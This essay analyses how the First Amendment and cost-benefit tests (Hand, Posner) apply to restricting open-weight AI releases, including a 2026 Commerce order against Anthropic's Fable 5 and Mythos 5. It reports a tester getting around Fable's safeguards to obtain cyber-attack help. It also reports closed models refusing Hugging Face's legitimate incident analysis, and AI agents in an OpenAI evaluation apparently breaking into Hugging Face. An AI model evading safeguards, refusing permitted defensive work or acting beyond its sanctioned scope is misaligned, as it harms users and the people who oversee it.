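Intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card in protest, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government's interest in keeping the cards intact didn't depend on what burning them expressed. Under the *O'Brien* test, a restriction must serve "an important or substantial governmental interest" unrelated to suppressing expression, and its incidental effect on speech must be "no greater than is essential." The last phrase sounds stricter than it is, because the Court has said elsewhere that the government needn't choose the least restrictive measure available.

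This standard keeps most of Hand's test but splits it into separate requirements. Gravity becomes the importance of the government's interest, which is easy to show, since the Court has accepted keeping broadcast television available and preventing petty crime. Probability becomes the requirement, quoted in *Junger*, that the harm be more than conjecture. Necessity becomes the limit on incidental effects. But the judge never multiplies gravity by probability or compares the result with everything the public would lose. Formally, a rule against mass-casualty weapons faces the same test as a rule against petty theft, although few judges would demand equally good evidence for both.

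California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how this would work for weights. The bill would have required developers of very large models either to certify that a model couldn't reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties or similar harm, or to take precautions against such use. A developer can't enforce most precautions once it has published its weights, so the bill would have blocked some open releases. The Lawfare essay argues that the bill would have passed intermediate scrutiny, because it would have restricted weights for the dangerous things they enable, and only when the developer couldn't certify the model.

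The essay argues that if safety testers get a model to design a new biological weapon and the developer can't reliably stop it from doing so, California could keep the model off the market until someone finds a fix. It compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. In its view, the law should fail if officials reject every safety certificate unread or set a standard they know no developer can meet.

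The government may find it harder than the paper suggests to show that a restriction would actually reduce the harm. If the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, as Raschka estimated, a ban on American releases may delay the harm only briefly. The government could argue that three months is enough to repair vulnerable software, or that the American model is far ahead in the one skill that matters. But it would need evidence, and claiming that the model is dangerous wouldn't establish the marginal risk of releasing it.

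The strength of the evidence required depends partly on who makes the prediction. The Supreme Court gives substantial deference to Congress's predictions when Congress has held hearings and built a record, as it did in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), a cable television case. This deference returns some of the weighing to the legislature, where Justice Frankfurter wanted it in *Dennis*. An official acting alone, with no published record, has a weaker claim to deference.

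### Rules aimed at what weights express

If a law singles out models for their ideas, or if a court accepts Paradis's argument that weights are pure speech, the government must satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the parties would dispute the government's proof and whether a narrower rule would work.

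Two Supreme Court decisions suggest very different standards for how much proof the government needs to restrict speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The studies California cited showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects on aggression. The Court held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice." But a year earlier, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, it had let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. It accepted, without asking for hard proof, officials' judgement that the training would free resources for violence and make the groups look legitimate.

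A government lawyer defending a limit on weights would rely on *Holder*, and the developer would rely on *Brown*. Paradis himself says that strict scrutiny has not always been fatal in national-security cases. But the *Holder* majority stressed that the law covered only work done in coordination with the groups, and a developer that publishes a model for everybody isn't coordinating with anyone, so *Brown* is the closer precedent for ordinary open releases. Under *Brown*, an enormous harm whose probability is poorly known might not be enough to justify the limit, though Hand would have concluded that it was.

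### Whether imminence makes sense for weights

The imminence requirement from *Brandenburg* applies to advocacy. A judge would have little reason to extend it to weights, because counter-speech can't stop a tool from working. Someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers has already decided to do it and is looking for help.

Applying the imminence requirement literally would also give strange results. An attacker can use a model to find software flaws on the day the model is released, whereas building a biological weapon might take months of laboratory work. A court that insisted on imminence could therefore uphold a rule against models that find software flaws and strike down a rule against models that help build biological weapons, even though a biological weapon could kill far more people.

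Courts have already declined to require imminence for some kinds of practical help. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of men who had supplied a computer program for recording illegal bets, holding that the program was too closely tied to the crime for the First Amendment to protect it. Paradis lists other subjects on which appeals courts have let governments punish instructions, including tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. These cases give the government only limited support for restricting model weights, because the men in *Mendelsohn* had every reason to think their program was for bookmaking, while most people who download an open-weight model are students, companies and hobbyists.

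The requirement also keeps officials from acting on long chains of guesswork like the one in *Dennis*. If courts drop it for weights, they need some other check, and testing can provide part of one. Nobody in 1950 could test whether the Communist Party was able to overthrow the government, but an evaluator can now test whether a model writes working attack code. A court could reasonably require results like these before upholding a restriction, though it couldn't learn from them how many people will misuse the model.

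Requiring imminence still makes good sense for one kind of rule. If a government restricted a model because it wrote convincing propaganda, the harm would depend on readers believing the propaganda, and other people could answer it. The usual reasons for requiring imminence would then apply.

### Requiring a licence before release

A government can punish developers after they publish dangerous weights, or it can require them to get permission first. If weights are speech, requiring permission is a prior restraint, and the heavy presumption against such restraints from the Pentagon Papers case applies. The government has an unusually good reason to require permission, because no fine will bring the weights back. But the government lost the Pentagon Papers case even though that publication couldn't be undone either.

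Punishing developers afterwards is also difficult, because the law must settle how much they have to know to be liable. An appeal now before the Eighth Circuit concerns a Minnesota law that makes AI companies liable for "nudification," or generating fake nude images of real people, even if they didn't intend it. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) writes that the ruling may settle what state of mind a court must find before holding an AI company liable.

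The rules for licensing speech come mostly from film censorship cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Baltimore cinema manager who had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The Court found that the state's procedure made it too easy for officials to suppress films. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Later cases added that a licensing law must give officials clear standards. Mark and Scher list much the same safeguards for licensing AI models. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion found the encryption rules unconstitutional largely because they lacked these safeguards.

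A model licence might need fewer of these protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in a park, the Court held that a scheme that doesn't consider the content of speech needs adequate standards and access to a court, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. So a regulator that licenses models strictly by their capabilities has an easier legal standard to meet than one that also considers the political opinions in their output.

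Regulators won't know which set of rules applies until somebody sues, and by then they may have been running a licensing scheme for years. Vagle (2026) sensibly argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The protections would be useful even if a court later ruled that weights aren't speech, because an agency that has to publish its standard and defend its evidence to a judge is less likely to act on a bad estimate.

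A quick decision would be the hardest protection to provide. A film censor can watch a whole film in an afternoon, but no amount of testing will reveal everything a model can do. Mark and Scher point to the approval systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants as templates, but those approvals can take years, which could be longer than a model stays useful. If the law instead lets the developer publish once a short deadline passes, an understaffed agency might not stop a dangerous model in time, and the release would be permanent. One solution is to require the agency to ask a court for a brief extension and explain what it still has to test.

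### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government has already imposed a licence requirement on two AI models, although neither had open weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. According to the company, the letter told it to suspend access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

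The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something, without public rulemaking first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to AI models and access to them unprecedented. As its legal basis, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a handful of countries such as Russia and China, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but it applied to foreigners from all countries and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

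The two sides disagreed about the facts that Hand's test depends on. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got around Fable's safeguards and obtained help amounting to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order took two leading models away from every user for almost no reduction in risk. The government published no evidence that would let an outsider judge which account was right. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, blamed the lack of any trusted, standard process for checking such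 a claim and choosing a proportionate response.

The order's legality depended largely on whether someone who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the user of a hosted model sees only its replies, not the weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. Its best argument for treating hosted access as an export is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the rules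 don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Export law fits model weights much better than it fits access to a model. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself," and the Harvard essay also says that giving someone access to them is probably a release. So Commerce may have firmer authority to stop a developer from sending private weights abroad than it had to switch off Fable. But the export rules exempt widely available software. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 rule covering weights also exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. If Commerce tried to forbid publishing weights, it would be doing what the State Department did to Bernstein, except that people can't read weights.

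Statutes may limit the government's power to restrict model weights as much as the First Amendment does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which makes it riskier for the Commerce Department to interpret "export" broadly.

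Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes. The emergency-powers statute bars controls on "informational materials," and Legion claimed that Fable and its outputs qualified, which comes close to a free-speech argument. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the claims.

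No judge ruled on any of this. Commerce first let some trusted partners use the models again, then withdrew the order entirely on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Legion then dropped its suit. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). That question is still open, and the government could send another such letter.

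A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, suggests how judges might divide. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national-security concerns (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither court was deciding whether weights are speech, but the judges differed over how far to trust officials who say that a company's AI is dangerous, and a case about open weights could easily depend on that.

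### Bills that would require approval

Since the summer the administration has reviewed new models under a framework it hasn't made public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at about the time it lifted the controls on Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. A secret standard fails the most basic requirement for licensing speech. The government could answer that companies cooperate voluntarily, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech on their behalf. The request to OpenAI was somewhat threatening because it came two weeks after an order that shut down Anthropic's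 best models.

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, compares it with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

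For open weights, the main constitutional difference between requiring approval and giving the government only a power to block is what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under an approval requirement like Schiff's, the developer has to wait for permission, so a slow agency can suppress a model without showing that it is dangerous. *Freedman* was meant to prevent that. Under a power to block, the developer can publish unless an official acts, which is easier to defend in court but works only if the official hears about the release in time. A law could combine the two by requiring notice before release and giving the regulator a fixed number of days to test the model and persuade a judge to block it. That would put the burden of proof on the government and let a judge see the evidence of gravity and added probability before the weights became impossible to recall.

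## Turning the test into a calculation for a release

A judge, regulator or developer with good evidence about a model still has to turn that evidence into an answer. Multiplying P by L and comparing the result with B takes a few seconds. People mostly go wrong before that, by not making clear what they are comparing.

### Setting up the comparison

Whoever does the calculation should first write down exactly what the developer would publish, when, and with what safeguards, and what would happen instead. P and B depend on which two policies are being compared. A three-month delay, for example, burdens the public less than a permanent ban but also prevents less harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: keeping a model on the developer's servers, giving selected defenders an early copy before publishing it, publishing the weights with default safeguards, and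 publishing them with almost none.

Companies have not chosen this comparison carefully. Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities compares a model with a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's thresholds name no comparison at all. A world without generative AI is the wrong alternative for a release decision, because other companies' models will still exist if the developer withholds its own.

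The period matters too. Commey assumes that anyone denied the weights will eventually find a substitute, perhaps by stealing a copy or waiting for a rival's release. After t years, the release has added this much to what a group can do:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is assumed, not measured. At that rate, release adds 39 per cent of the model's usefulness after one year and 6 per cent after three. For opportunists with almost no other way to get such a model, release adds nearly all of the model's usefulness at both dates. A calculation based only on the third year would therefore miss most of what sophisticated attackers gain. B has to cover the same period as P.

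The analyst then lists the harms, each with its own size and probability. Some entries may be negative, because a model that helps defenders repair software can make certain attacks less likely. The analyst can subtract that benefit from P or count the loss of that benefit as part of B, but doing both would make the release look better than it is.

Hand's test favours restriction if B is less than P × L. Dividing B by L gives the break-even probability, at which the test favours neither restricting nor releasing. If, for illustration, a restriction would cost $200 million and prevent a $100 billion harm, the break-even probability is 0.2 per cent.

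### Marginal risk

Suppose that an attack has probability p₀ and would do harm L₀ if the developer holds the model back, and that release changes these to p₁ and L₁. The release is responsible only for the difference in expected harm:

marginal risk = (p₁ × L₁) − (p₀ × L₀)

If release makes the attack more likely but no worse, this reduces to (p₁ − p₀) × L, which is P × L. If it makes the attack worse but no more likely, the harm to count is L₁ − L₀. If a gang would have done $3 billion of damage with existing tools and does $5 billion with the new model, the release has added $2 billion.

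Using the total probability instead can produce a huge error. Say that a $10 billion attack has a 3 per cent chance of happening without the release and a 3.2 per cent chance with it. Multiplying 3.2 per cent by $10 billion gives $320 million, but the release adds only $20 million. (These figures are illustrative, as are those for the gang.)

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that people should judge open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publication. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations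 still lack such a systematic comparison, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open weights add to what closed models already pose.

An open model may be much more useful to an attacker than a closed model with the same test scores, because the closed model's developer keeps control of it. An evaluator who compares only the scores will underestimate the marginal risk of publishing weights.

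Marginal risk can also mislead when developers keep moving the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases that a case-by-case review misses can compound. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by a tenth, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original. Two developers could also each excuse a release by pointing to the other's plans. A regulator can guard against both problems by also calculating the combined risk of all expected releases against a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

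### Posner's expanded formula

In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading advocate of applying economics to law, expanded Hand's test into a formula for free-speech cases. As Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, sets it out, a court should uphold a restriction if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ

Posner splits the burden into V, the value of the speech that the restriction suppresses, and E, the cost of legal error. E is there because even a well-meant rule will suppress some harmless speech, and because judges belong to the government whose restrictions they review. On the harm side, i is the yearly discount rate, which gives less weight to later harms, and n is the number of years until the harm.

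Take an illustrative release that adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the lost speech is worth $0.6 billion and legal error costs $0.3 billion, the burden is $0.9 billion, so the formula favours restriction when the harm would be immediate. If the harm is five years away and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the expected harm shrinks:

$1 billion / 1.03⁵ = $0.86 billion

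This is less than $0.9 billion, so the formula now favours release. With these figures, the answer changes once the harm is a little more than three and a half years away. Under the imminence requirement, by contrast, even a short delay can rule out a restriction.

Hammer points out that discounting a later harm is different from thinking it less likely. Defenders may develop a vaccine within five years, which is a reason to lower P. Discounting gives a later harm less weight even if it is certain to happen. Hand accepted lowering P for such reasons but rejected discounting, so Posner's formula matches his test only when the discount rate, i, is zero.

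Discounting is especially controversial when the harm is death. At an annual rate of 3 per cent, 1,000 deaths in fifty years count as much as 228 today, and at 7 per cent they count as much as 34. It is hard to explain to the people who will die why their lives should matter less. Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell reply, in *On discounting regulatory benefits*, that discounting applies to the money that might be spent on reducing risks to lives, not to the lives themselves. They treat fairness to later generations as a separate problem, and think that refusing to discount will often hurt those generations. Revesz (1999), in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives*, distinguishes a delayed harm to someone alive now from a harm to someone not yet born. The way people compare their own present and future welfare doesn't tell them how to weigh one generation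 against another.

American agencies have official discount rates. The White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Under the 2003 version, agencies calculate results at both 3 and 7 per cent, with lower rates as a check when a rule affects later generations. In the example above, a 1 per cent rate would put the expected harm at $0.95 billion and favour restriction again. But most harms that people fear from a model would come within a few years, and discounting over five years at 3 per cent lowers the expected harm by only 14 per cent. An estimate of P could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the discount rate will decide only very close cases.

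### Putting a figure on gravity

To compare deaths with lost benefits, an analyst usually needs a price for preventing a death. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life and estimate it from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

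At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million. This is fairly close to the threshold for catastrophic risk in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 trillion harm in Posner's formula would correspond to about 70,000 deaths.

Other agencies have recently changed how they use these values. The Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped a policy of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, or as much as about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone would prevent. The agency's reason was that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, according to Arnold &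 Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

The agency's worry about false certainty applies much more strongly to AI-assisted attacks, because there is far less data on them than on air pollution. But when everything else in the sum is in dollars, leaving deaths out values them at zero. It is better to give the number of deaths beside the dollar figure and show how the answer changes with the dollar value assigned to each death.

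The method also fails for the largest harms. What people pay to avoid a tiny personal risk is a poor guide to how bad it would be to lose a tenth of the population, along with much of the government and the hospitals. Valuing everyone alive at $14.2 million each gives a total of about a thousand years of world output, which nobody could pay, and still leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

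Cyber harms need a different calculation because attacks happen all the time. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm from each success. They do this with and without the AI assistance, and the difference is the harm it adds. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a yearly harm of $200 million. If a release raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $360 million, so the release adds $160 million. If only the number of attempts had risen, the release would have added $40 million.

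Even the existing level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 1 per cent increase would therefore be $5 billion on the global estimate and $166 million on the FBI's figure. The global estimate is also an imperfect measure of damage, because it includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property.

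They then ask how far a developer would have to limit access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Their answer is about 1.5 per cent of the exposure that a public API would create, which implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year through the API. Open weights could do even more damage. But Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also compare the harm with a threshold taken from statute, not with what the public would lose, so their calculation doesn't show whether a release is worthwhile. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support an estimate.

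An analyst should put harms of different sizes on separate lines, because the worst ones are usually the least likely. These illustrative figures cover one release over three years:

| Harm | Size (L) | Added probability (P) | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack | $2 billion | 5% | $100 million |
| Attack killing 1,000 people | $14.2 billion | 0.2% | $28 million |
| Pandemic killing 1 million people | $14.2 trillion | 0.001% | $142 million |
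| Total | | | $270 million |

Multiplying the pandemic's harm by the cyberattack's probability would give $710 billion, more than 2,600 times the correct total. Keeping the harms on separate lines also shows that over half of the expected harm comes from the pandemic, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. If a developer could remove that danger without withholding the rest of the model, the case for a complete ban would be much weaker.

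### Hammer's objection

Hammer accepts that Posner's formula is a reasonable way to frame the question, but he writes that as a general claim it is "little different from saying that the judge should always make the correct decision." Almost everyone agrees that a restriction should do more good than harm, but they disagree about the quantities, which the formula doesn't supply.

People can compare wheat and shoes because both have market prices, but free speech has none. Hammer worries that judges will rely on their personal preferences instead, and he cites the law professor Laurence Tribe's warning that decision-makers tend to neglect whatever is hard to measure. With a model release, the neglected items could be on either side of the calculation. A company's lost sales are easy to count, but the value of letting outside researchers study a model and the fear that people would feel after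 an attack are harder to measure.

He also notices that Posner's formula lets a judge approve a broad ban that passes, even when a narrower one would prevent the same harm with less loss. Hand's wording avoids this by allowing only as much restriction as is necessary. Posner later moved to a formula for the best level of strictness, which *Free speech by the numbers* (Price, 2009) reproduces. This formula meets the objection, but judges would need to know how the losses and benefits change with every small tightening of a rule, when they can barely estimate them for one version of it.

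The calculation is still useful, although Hammer is right about what the formula can't do. Two people who fill in the same lines can see whether they disagree about the probability of an attack, the number of deaths or the value of open research. They can then look for evidence on that point, or find that no evidence would settle it.

### Adding up small burdens and large losses

Adding up all the burdens and expected losses can hide who bears them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a recent article in the *California Law Review*, argues that courts should first compare the highest burden on any one person with the highest expected loss to any one person, before adding up the totals.

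Its best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a crash. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature would have cost $137 million across all its cars and saved only $49.5 million. The jury still found Ford negligent. In a later case about cigarette lighters, the plaintiff showed that childproofing would cost the maker $50 million and prevent $200–270 million in losses. The plaintiff also showed that it would cost each buyer only cents, while the danger to a family with children was far greater. The Illinois Supreme Court let that claim go forward.

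The approach works well for some harms from open models. If a model makes fake nude images of real people, each victim may suffer badly, while a user who loses that function loses very little. It works less well for a catastrophe that could strike anyone. In an illustrative case, a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 of a country's 340 million people. Each person's added risk of death is about 1 in 340 million, worth roughly four cents at $14.2 million a life. A researcher who needs the weights might lose thousands of dollars without them. A court that stopped at that comparison would favour release no matter how many countries were exposed to the same attack, so for a widespread danger the total losses on each side have to matter more.

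### The formula in a negligence suit

A person injured through the misuse of a published model could sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury. The Hand formula bears on whether the developer failed to meet its duty, as it did for the barge owner who left no one aboard.

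The victim's lawyer would therefore name a particular precaution, which needn't be withholding the weights. Suppose that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would have cost $5 million and reduced the chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. The filtering would have prevented $10 million of expected harm, so under the formula the developer was negligent to skip it. These figures are illustrative too, but the precaution is realistic, because Tse and colleagues report that filtering resists later tampering much better than safeguards added after training, without hurting performance on unrelated tasks.

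The jury should use the probability that a careful developer would have estimated on the day of release, even though the attack has happened by the time of trial. The developer would probably argue that the attacker could have used another model. That argument reduces P, and it could also defeat the claim on causation if the same injury would have happened anyway.

In practice, judges rarely decide cases this way. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. On Wright's reading, even the barge case was decided on other grounds. Federal appeals courts cited that case only 57 times between 1947 and July 2002, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's court. Judges almost never instruct juries to use the formula. The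 lighter case, which came after Wright's count, shows that a plaintiff can still use the formula effectively.

According to Wright, courts pay more attention to people's rights and to who is endangering whom for whose benefit. Most people think it is wrong to expose strangers to a serious risk for private gain, even when the gain is larger than the expected loss, and companies that seem to have done so often have to pay punitive damages. So a developer should be careful about how it uses the formula. A memo that weighs its expected profits against the price of strangers' lives could hurt it with a jury as much as Ford's figures hurt Ford. A record of the precautions it considered, and of the burden each would have placed on the public as well as the company, would be much easier to defend.

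## Estimating what a restriction costs and whether a narrower one would do

The burden of a restriction (B) falls mostly on people who mean no harm, and much of it is hard to see. For example, a company that can't download a model pays more for another one, or a researcher drops a project. To estimate B, an analyst has to ask what each group would do without the model, just as estimating marginal risk requires asking what an attacker would do without it.

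Suppose that 50,000 organisations would each save $20,000 a year by running a new open-weight model instead of paying for a closed one. Withholding it for a year would cost them $1 billion. But if four-fifths of them could save just as much with an open-weight model that is already out, the cost drops to $200 million. Even that overstates what society loses, because some of the customers' extra spending becomes profit for closed companies. (These figures are illustrative.)

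Substitutes therefore reduce both sides of Hand's test. If Kimi K3 is nearly as good as an unreleased American model, stopping the American release prevents little harm, but users also lose little as long as they can still use K3. People who argue that a ban would be futile because Chinese models are available, and also that it would badly hurt American users, need to specify which ban they mean. Both claims could be true of a ban on using Chinese models, but they could hardly both be true of a ban that covers only American releases.

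### The case for openness

In late July 2026, about a week after K3 appeared, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models. K3 had approached the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

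The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that startups, universities and public institutions could build on strong models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Competition would spread from models to chips and cloud services, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights, but they think relying on a few closed models is also dangerous because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That standard would exclude a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so it works much like Masur's probability threshold.

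Alex Gladstein, who helps the Human Rights Foundation train activists to use AI, makes a more political argument in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. A dissident who plans a protest with a closed model sends the plan to a company's servers, where a government can demand it or a spy can steal it, while a model running on the dissident's own laptop doesn't send the plan to anyone. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out many people under authoritarian governments.

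Most of the letter's first signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and, according to Gladstein, has acquired Hugging Face, the site where many people download them. Microsoft rents out computing power, Dell sells servers, Mistral builds open-weight models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that want cheaper AI. PPC Land reported that the letter had 77 signatories by 27 July.

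OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed a few days late. As recently as 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's concerns, so OpenAI may have signed partly because of public pressure. The long list of signatories is decent evidence that many businesses value open weights, but it doesn't help much in estimating B.

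### How good the evidence is

Researchers benefit from open weights because they can examine and modify a model directly. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that open weights bring more people into AI research, including some with few resources. NTIA also warned that banning releases would cut off evidence needed to judge later ones, so a ban can make future estimates of P, the probability of harm, worse. The best numbers on the research benefit are download counts, such as the three million a month for gpt-oss-120b, but they measure demand rather than discoveries. A developer can also give vetted researchers the weights without publishing them, so B, the burden of a restriction, should include only the research that everyone else would lose. The letter's claim that openness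 leads to better safeguards rests mostly on an analogy with software.

The evidence on price is better. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competition that customers can adapt and run themselves. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls K3's price dramatically lower than those of comparable models. But Moonshot also sells K3 from its own servers, and would presumably still charge less than its American rivals if it kept the weights private. B should therefore include only the part of the saving that customers get because they can run the model themselves or buy access from other companies that host it.

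Claims about innovation are harder to test. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that open weights let anyone build a "harness," the software that turns a model into a product for a particular job, while companies with closed models will build only a few. This is plausible, although the essay's example of an excellent harness, Claude Code, runs on a closed model.

The privacy benefit needs less statistical proof, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. It is much less clear how many people benefit. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Someone who rents a server to run K3 has to trust the cloud company instead of Moonshot. Gladstein concedes that the models small enough for a phone are too weak for the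 personal agents activists need. For now, withholding one very large model would do little direct harm to a dissident with a laptop, though it might also prevent people from deriving smaller models from it.

The most concrete evidence is about defence. After attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the logs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and analysed about 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the attackers were AI agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, which supports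 the letter's point that closed models aren't automatically safe.

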